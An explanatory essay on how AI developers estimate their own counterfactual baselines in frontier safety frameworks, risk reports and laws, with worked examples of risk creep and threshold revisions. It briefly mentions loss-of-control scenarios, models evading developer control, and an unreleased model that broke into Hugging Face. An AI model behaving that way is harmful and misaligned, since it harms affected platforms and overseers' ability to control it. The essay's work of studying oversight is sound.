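# When AI developers estimate their own counterfactuals in safety and risk reports

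## What a counterfactual estimate is and why developers make their own

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the thing being assessed. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now estimate counterfactuals about their own products. They ask how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, compared with what that person could do without it, or how much faster AI research moves because AI does part of the work. Developers have promised stronger safeguards or closer review once the estimated difference grows large enough, and the company that made the promise usually makes the estimate too.

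Developers make the promises in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues counted thirteen by October 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

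Within a framework, a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or assess the risk more closely. For example, if a model could help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must guard against that use. The threshold uses the model's ability as a proxy for the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aviation, where American regulators cap the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour.

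A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models, including the evidence and reasoning behind the assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. The company's own specialists draft the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough.

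### The outcome that nobody can observe

The effect of something is the outcome that occurred with it minus the outcome that would have occurred without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this for a single unit *u*, which might be a person, a team or a company:

$$\text{effect on } u = Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Here $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome if *u* gets the treatment *t*, and $Y_c(u)$ is the outcome if *u* gets the alternative *c* instead. Nobody can observe both, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend that same year on the old one, so her score under the old course does not exist.

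He also described two ways around it. An engineer who has watched a machine behave identically for months can use last week's reading in place of today's missing one. Instead of studying a single case, a researcher can compare the average outcome of people who get the treatment with that of people who do not, and use the difference to estimate the average effect. Both methods rest on assumptions that no one can fully test.

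AI developers need both. The averaging method suits uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than at the baseline. A developer can give one group the model and another group only internet search, then compare their results. But the developer wants an answer before anyone has used the model to cause a catastrophe, so the task has to be a harmless stand-in, and even the "observed" outcome is partly a forecast of how people would do at the real task.

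AI research acceleration, the increase in the rate of AI progress caused by using AI to do AI research, is harder to estimate because no company identical to Anthropic worked through 2026 without AI. Trials on individual engineers are of limited help because, as Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on things like computing power. So the estimate relies on the engineer's method, with the company's earlier pace as the substitute for the missing outcome.

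### Three kinds of baseline

Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and "without the model" can mean several alternatives. A baseline is the stated reference case used in place of the counterfactual. AI developers use a world without capable AI, the past trend, or a world that already contains their rivals' models.

A world without capable AI is the most stable of these baselines. In practice it often means the technology of 2023, so next year's model is compared with the same baseline as this year's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the industry's own association, lists the drawbacks. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that is alone in keeping a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors. Some risks also don't exist in a world without capable AI.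 No AI system could escape human control before there were capable ones, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats loss-of-control scenarios as having no baseline, which makes a ratio such as "twice the risk" meaningless for them.

The past trend is the natural baseline for research speed, but comparing against it can give a very different answer from comparing against a world without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and that AI has brought it back to the old pace. Progress would then match the past trend, even though it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. In July 2026, Anthropic considered this case and decided that it would not cross the company's threshold for automated research, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress rather than steady progress. That reading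 is defensible, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress at the company without the threshold being crossed.

Developers can compare their model with rivals' models to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by other models and tools. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' frameworks explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparisons with competitors' models. This is reasonable up to a point, because strict safeguards on a model may protect few people if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. But Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

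Readers often cannot tell which baseline a developer is using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found that the policies were inconsistent in specifying it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it is also unclear whether the existing AI systems in the baseline include the developer's own. If they do, a developer raises its own baseline with every release.

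### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a team attempts a harmful task. It succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 4% with models already public, and 5% with a developer's new model. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once uplift reaches 2.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with new model | Uplift | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 5% | 2.5 times | Crossed |
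| Models already public | 4% | 5% | 1.25 times | Not crossed |

The model and its test results are the same in both rows, but the developer is required to strengthen safeguards in one case and to do nothing in the other.

Now suppose the new model becomes public and joins the baseline, and three more models follow in the same way, each 1.25 times as helpful as the last. The success rate goes from 4% to 5%, then 6.25%, 7.8% and 9.8%. No release comes near the threshold of 2, but together the four multiply the success rate by about 2.4 (1.25⁴), and the team now succeeds almost five times as often as it would without AI. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Growth is exponential in this example because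 each model multiplies the success rate by the same factor.

Ratios also leave out the size of the harm. A rise from 2% to 5% is three extra successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 0.002% to 0.005% is the same ratio with a thousandth of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends stating increases in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths would kill far more people than the same percentage rise in shark-attack deaths. Absolute increases still depend on the choice of baseline. The invented model adds three percentage points on one baseline and one percentage point on the other.

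### Why the developer makes the estimate

Developers estimate their own counterfactuals mostly because nobody else has access to the evidence. An outsider cannot test a model that the company has not released, read the logs of how its engineers use it, or ask those engineers how they would manage without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

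Developers also have reasons to keep such evidence to themselves. Anthropic later gave METR extensive access to internal data, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. It said the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is serious, since safety frameworks are meant partly to guard against a faster race. But the redactions also leave readers unable to redo the estimate.

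The problem is that the estimate helps determine the developer's own obligations. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when two conditions are met: the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research, and the public risk report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The company's oversight trust can also request a review, and Anthropic may invite one voluntarily. But a low estimate of AI research acceleration removes one trigger for an independent check on that estimate. It also means that certain promises to delay development do not apply, since they cover only models past the threshold.

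Some real estimates are close enough to a threshold for this to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Honest error, selective choice and manipulation

A developer's estimate can be wrong without bad faith. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Even honest errors may lean in one direction. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors',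 and that commercial pressure encourages both errors.

Selective choice is different, because every step in it can be correct. The developer in the invented example could report an uplift of 1.25 and explain that it had compared the model with those already public, and an auditor who checked each figure would find no mistake. Developers have a lot of room for this kind of choice when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had "multiple plausible interpretations". Readers can rarely detect selection from a single estimate, but they can detect it when many estimates lean in the same direction or when a developer departs from a method it had committed to beforehand.

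Manipulation changes the baseline itself. Suppose the invented developer is preparing a stronger model that would raise the team's success rate to 9%. Compared with public models at 4%, that is an uplift of 2.25, which crosses the threshold. If the developer first releases its 5% model, the baseline rises to 5%, the stronger model's uplift falls to 1.8, and the obligation disappears. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the early release was manipulation or had an innocent commercial motive. A competitor's release of a 5% model would have the same effect on the baseline.

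A company can also change the baseline itself. Anthropic's changelog records revisions to its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026. The company published plausible reasons, including that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, a company that can revise the baseline has more freedom than one that can only estimate against it. Better data reduces honest error, but it does much less to prevent selective choices and nothing to limit the estimator's control over the baseline.

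### An older arrangement

Governments have dealt with self-interested estimates in other fields for decades. In transfer pricing, a multinational group estimates the price two unrelated firms would have agreed on for a deal that took place inside the group. This "arm's-length price" determines how much profit each country can tax. Developers of emissions projects estimate the emissions that would have occurred without the project and earn credits for any reduction below this baseline. Large banks use risk models to estimate their own potential losses, and supervisors use the results to set how much capital the banks must hold.

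The bank case fits least well, because a bank's estimate is a forecast and later losses can show that it was bad. Nobody can observe the price that the unrelated firms would have agreed, or the emissions that would have occurred without the project. AI developers' estimates of uplift and acceleration have the same weakness.

Anthropic has written that the best long-run arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. Developers would still write the analyses under that arrangement. People disagree about who should make the counterfactual estimate and who should check it. Some would accept a developer's estimate if it is documented and made in good faith. Others would have outsiders with internal access test it, and still others would have someone other than the developer set the baseline.

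## Where safety frameworks and laws depend on a counterfactual

Three clauses in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, depend on a counterfactual: a threshold for novel weapons, a threshold for automated research, and a clause on marginal risk. Each has a different baseline, and Anthropic makes all three estimates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy's February rewrite from the research institute GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Other developers' baselines range from the tools of 2021 to their rivals' latest releases. California and New York law and the EU's code of practice also include comparisons of this kind.

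### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

This threshold concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic defines a model as crossing it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon, when the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline.

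A fixed year keeps the baseline stable, but the footnote gives 2023 only as an example, so Anthropic's experts could choose another year without violating the policy.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to a wider set of dangerous uses. These protections include classifiers that block harmful requests and constant testing for ways around them. Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend policies to governments. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse the model, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unconditionally on its own.

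The wording dates from May 2026. The earlier threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" teams, such as moderately resourced ones with expert backing, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The revision lowered the damage required but raised the help required, from significant assistance to replacing a specialist. It is hard to say which version is stricter, but the new one states a baseline, which the old one lacked. Anthropic's separate threshold for people with basic technical training who build known weapons still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" them, with no baseline given.

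### The research threshold from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic rewrote its test for automated research twice in five months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The period was fixed and nobody had to imagine a world without AI, though people could still disagree about how fast AI advanced in those years.

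Readers pointed out that the sentence could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) replied on its policy page that it meant the rate of progress, and rewrote the test in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to further acceleration.

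Anthropic called the April update minor on its policy page, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. One of them replaced a baseline from a specific historical period with a hypothetical rate that only the company could estimate.

In July, Anthropic kept the hypothetical rate and added a historical one. Progress now has to be at least double both the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest past rate that the company sustained without them, over at least three generations of models. Let $r$ be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, $b$ the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and $p$ the fastest such past rate. Then the speed tests are:

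$$\text{Version 3.1: } r \ge 2b \qquad\qquad \text{Version 3.4: } r \ge 2\max(b, p)$$

Anthropic made the change so that constant or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would be without AI. In that case, something other than AI must be holding progress back, such as a shortage of chips or of easy discoveries. The company reasoned in its changelog that if such limits keep offsetting AI's contribution, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate.

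The two tests can give different results, as in the following example with invented numbers. The fastest past rate is 1, and AI accounts for the whole difference between the rate without AI and the actual rate.

| Case | Rate without AI ($b$) | Actual rate ($r$) | AI's effect ($r/b$) | Version 3.1 speed test | Version 3.4 speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 times | Met | Met |
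| Progress is constant | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 times | Met | Not met |
| Progress is slowing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 times | Met | Not met |
| Progress is speeding up | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 times | Met | Not met |

Anthropic's reason covers the constant and slowing cases but not the last one. In that case, AI has tripled the rate of progress and the company is moving 80% faster than it ever did without AI, but the model still fails the July test, which requires twice the old record. One could argue that "dramatic" acceleration needs a high bar and that twice the old record is a clear place to set it, but that is not the argument in the changelog. Anthropic does say in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder consequences, and one of these would suit the last case well.

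The July version also made the condition about the future harder to meet. The April version required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while the July version requires further acceleration to seem "likely". The changelog does not list this change separately.

The July test is easier to check in one respect. Whenever the rate without AI would be below the old record, the speed test only requires the company to compare actual progress with past progress. The hypothetical rate matters when Anthropic thinks that progress would have beaten the old record anyway, perhaps because it bought far more computing power. Suppose the actual rate is 2.4. An estimate of 1.1 without AI gives a ratio of 2.2, which meets the test, while an estimate of 1.3 gives a ratio of about 1.8, which does not. Outsiders could not observe which estimate was right.

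Estimating the past rate also takes judgement, because Anthropic has to decide which generations of models it built without "significant" help from AI. If it includes a generation that AI helped with significantly, that rate goes up and the threshold becomes harder to reach. The fixed dates in version 3.0 avoided this problem.

### Why double the rate means 81 times

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making in one year the progress it would make in two years at baseline. In its example, computing power triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, meaning that they get the same result with a third of the computing power. Together these give a 9-times "effective scaleup". Scaleups multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate means a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year, rather than 18 times.

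With this example, a yearly scaleup of $S$ corresponds to a rate of progress of

$$\frac{\ln S}{\ln 9}$$

times the baseline. For 81 the answer is 2, and for 18 it is about 1.3.

This makes the threshold harder to reach than it sounds. AI may improve algorithms quickly while doing little to speed up the construction of data centres. If computing power still only triples each year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or triple the normal rate of algorithmic progress. If AI doubled algorithmic progress, the scaleup would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is 1.5 times the baseline rate. So a company whose researchers had all become twice as productive could be well below the threshold, even if all the extra productivity went into better algorithms.

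The answer also depends on how the developer divides past progress between computing power and algorithms. If the same 9-times baseline came from a 2-times gain from computing power and a 4.5-times gain from algorithms, algorithmic progress would have to run at about 2.5 times its normal rate instead of 3 times. Anthropic's figures are only an illustration, but any real estimate of acceleration would also have to divide progress this way.

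Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, it classes the model as "highly capable". This classification triggers external review of heavily redacted reports and two promises about delay. Both promises also depend on estimates about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its protections match or exceed theirs. Neither promise applies if the evidence about competitors is unclear.

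### When rivals' risks enter the calculation

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already included this idea. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version, reproduces a footnote that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would then add only a small amount to the risk.

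The current clause, which is longer and has more conditions, applies when Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal contribution to that risk is small. The risk report must then cover how the company's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic did to alert the public and push for regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the company's board and its oversight trust must approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide alone.

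These are real constraints, and Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is limited. However, the same staff draft the estimate that the board approves, and the policy has no test for when a role becomes "major". The baseline also depends on the word "unavoidably". If competitors would slow down when Anthropic did, some of the risk they pose is avoidable, and Anthropic's marginal risk is larger than it would appear from a simple comparison of models. To estimate that marginal risk, Anthropic has to predict how its competitors would respond to a decision it has not made.

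OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause with different protections. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

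Judging overall risk also requires a counterfactual estimate, but the last condition sets a minimum standard for safeguards without one. Outsiders can at least partly check that standard by comparing two companies' safeguards, so it limits the damage a bad estimate of marginal risk can do. However, the standard drops whenever the least careful competitor becomes less careful. Anthropic's clause sets no such minimum, although the company separately commits to keeping its existing protections against known weapons whatever its competitors do.

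Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards for each new model are sufficient, and one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this factor mattered in a given decision.

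### OpenAI's baselines of 2021 and 2024

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then strengthen its security, and it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers had converged on thresholds like this, which measure uplift to non-experts.

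The choice of baseline year affects how much uplift a new model appears to provide. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so all the help that chatbots have added since then counts towards a new model's uplift, even if people can already get it from a rival's chatbot. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example year, which would include help from the earliest of these chatbots in the baseline.

OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The company must then strengthen its security. To apply this threshold, OpenAI has to imagine how its staff would be working without the model, much as Anthropic's hypothetical rate requires, and judge how much help from the model equals the help of such an engineer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July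 2026) reported that none of OpenAI's three new models reached this level.

A model can reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in two ways. It can be a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or it can cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The faster pace has to last for several months. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A fivefold speed-up is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, but the consequence is also much more severe. Progress at a steady pace would not meet either company's speed-up test, even if AI were responsible for all of it.

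A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so the threshold doesn't depend on a counterfactual. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as the company's first to reach that level. People can still disagree about whether a model has this ability, but they can settle more of the disagreement by testing the model, since they don't have to estimate what hackers would have done without it.

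OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. By then it had evidence that Astra might be Critical, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The changes OpenAI described concerned monitoring, alignment and security during training, and did not alter the 2021 and 2024 baselines or the clause about rivals. OpenAI classified Astra under the existing framework in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

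### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published in April 2026, is the latest of four versions since May 2024. It centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, defined the levels for misuse by the uplift a model provides and the additional harm expected as a result, which makes them counterfactual even without a dated baseline.

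Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, removed the dates from its test for research speed. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, the company compared AI progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates" and gave no figure, so the company can decide which years to use and how much acceleration is substantial. Version 3.1 then merged the research domain with misalignment and added a category called tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, described the update as an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

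Meta changed the counterfactual in its framework. Version 1.1 based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe. That test is very demanding, because a model doesn't uniquely enable anything if another tool would have worked too. A single comparable model from a competitor could keep Meta's model below the critical threshold. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced version 1.1 in April 2026, uses "substantially contribute" instead. A model can contribute substantially even when alternatives exist, so more models should meet this test.

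Meta also changed what it promises to do when a model reaches the critical threshold. Under the older version, if Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would "stop development" and take a set of listed measures. The corresponding sentence in the new version mentions only the measures. A threshold that is easier to cross gives less protection if the developer has to do less once a model crosses it.

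### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

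The act excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can already find much the same information in some source that is not a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. The counterfactual baseline is therefore today's public information without AI models, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion covers only information. A model that works out why a user's experiment failed may be giving help that no website offers, even if every fact it mentions is public.

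This baseline changes as people publish more information, some of which will have come from AI models. The act does not specify whether a website that reproduces a chatbot's answer counts as a source other than a foundation model. The developer initially decides whether the exclusion applies, and does not have to cover excluded risks in the assessments the act requires. California's attorney general can seek penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the act provides a good-faith defence.

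SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement is the act's most relevant to AI research acceleration, which happens inside the company. But SB 53 has no threshold or baseline for acceleration. Faster research matters under the act only if it creates a risk of one of the listed harms, such as a model evading its developer's control.

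The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". If someone else inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor and it could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. The baseline was therefore the same model with better protections, a comparison familiar to courts from product liability cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. The amended act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so New York's counterfactual is now essentially California's.

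The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model's design and safeguards. Developers rarely know this much about a competitor's model, so the reference will usually be one of their own earlier models.

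A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and no known difference between the models would increase the risk. The developer then does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk, so its own comparison can remove an outside check on its work, as with Anthropic's research threshold. But the code is much less open to risk creep than a framework that allows a fixed amount of uplift per release, because it allows almost no increase from one model to the next.

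In every row of the table below, the developer makes the initial estimate.

| Clause | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Example: only the best AI models of 2023 | Existing protections cover more uses |
| Anthropic, research | Expected rate without AI, and fastest past rate | Possible external review and delay |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | Risks "unavoidably" posed by others | Extra analysis; board and trust approval |
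| OpenAI, weapons (High) | Tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Researchers' work and pace of progress in 2024 | Stronger security, or a halt at Critical |
| OpenAI, rivals' releases | World with the rival's system in it | Safeguards may change, above a floor |
| Google DeepMind, research (version 3.0) | Historical rates | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta, catastrophic threats | No dated baseline; "substantially contribute" | Listed measures |
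| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Public information from non-AI sources | Risk falls outside the law's definition |
| EU code | An earlier model with acceptable risk | No external evaluators required |

A developer may have to use several of these baselines for one model. Anthropic documents its compliance with SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a separate document for California and the EU in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Different baselines can give conflicting results. If a dangerous laboratory protocol first appeared on a public website in 2024, a model that repeats it provides uplift over OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but California law does not count the risk from that information.

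## The view that a documented, good-faith estimate should stand

Different baselines can give conflicting results for the same model, so someone has to decide which estimate counts. On one view, the developer's estimate should stand if the developer made it in good faith and published its evidence and reasoning. Critics could overturn it by showing that it was dishonest or unreasonable, but not merely by preferring another number.

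Much of the case for relying on a developer's judgement comes from Anthropic and from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave his own views rather than the company's. For now, both prefer a developer's published argument to tests and safeguards fixed years in advance, but neither wants developers to have the final say permanently. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about external review, and Anthropic would eventually like third parties to judge developers' arguments.

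### What the developer knows

A developer knows how its models behave before release, how its staff use them, and what its next model can do. Even with access, outsiders can learn only part of this. Under its policy, Anthropic asks an external reviewer to comment within 30 days on a risk report written by people who work with the models every day.

Karnofsky adds that a company has little recourse if a reviewer with access to its secrets writes an unreasonable review, because it cannot argue its side in public without revealing sensitive details. Impartial reviewers are also scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviewing.

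A developer's information advantage covers only part of a counterfactual estimate. The developer has privileged access to its own model, but no special knowledge of what a weapons team could have done with the AI of 2023, and a government biodefence laboratory may know more about that. The developer knows even less about its rivals. Karnofsky himself argued against firmer promises about competitors partly because it is "very hard for us to know" how well they protect their models. So the argument is strongest for AI research acceleration, where the company's own past pace is part of the baseline, and weakest for marginal risk.

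### Why Anthropic gave up preset tests

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified some tests and a timetable in advance. A year later, Anthropic listed several ways it had not met the policy's exact terms. It finished one round of tests three days late, which it said improved their quality. It replaced the specified tasks for testing autonomy with tasks it considered better. In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, because it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They illustrate how a rule written in advance can require a worse test than the one available a year later.

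The October 2024 version therefore dropped preset tests and required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that preset tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Estimating biological risk takes judgement, because no formula combines quick tests that models mostly pass with long trials that are outdated by the time they finish. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

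Karnofsky makes a similar argument about fixed lists of safeguards. To meet its own security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect less glamorous security work.

These are good reasons to distrust preset tests, but they don't show that the developer's judgement is reliable. Evidence this ambiguous also makes it harder for readers to tell careful judgement from wishful thinking. Anthropic did act cautiously on the ambiguous biological evidence, switching on stronger safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were needed. But the company described the burden of those safeguards as reasonable, and good faith is harder to maintain when the cautious answer could stop development.

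### Honesty and its price

Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would need to protect its models against state-backed attackers once the models reached the next thresholds. Its leadership saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. He believed the company could not build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, so he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

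Version 3 mostly did this by attaching milder consequences to the findings. In a risk report, the company is supposed to describe the level of risk without having to prove that it has met a standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. GovAI reacted negatively at first but reached a similar conclusion, reasoning that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

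I find no reason in Karnofsky's account to limit the worry to Anthropic's old policy.

If a company that takes safety seriously feels this much pressure, any developer's estimate is least trustworthy when a lot depends on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a blunter version of this objection, that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed, though gracefully.

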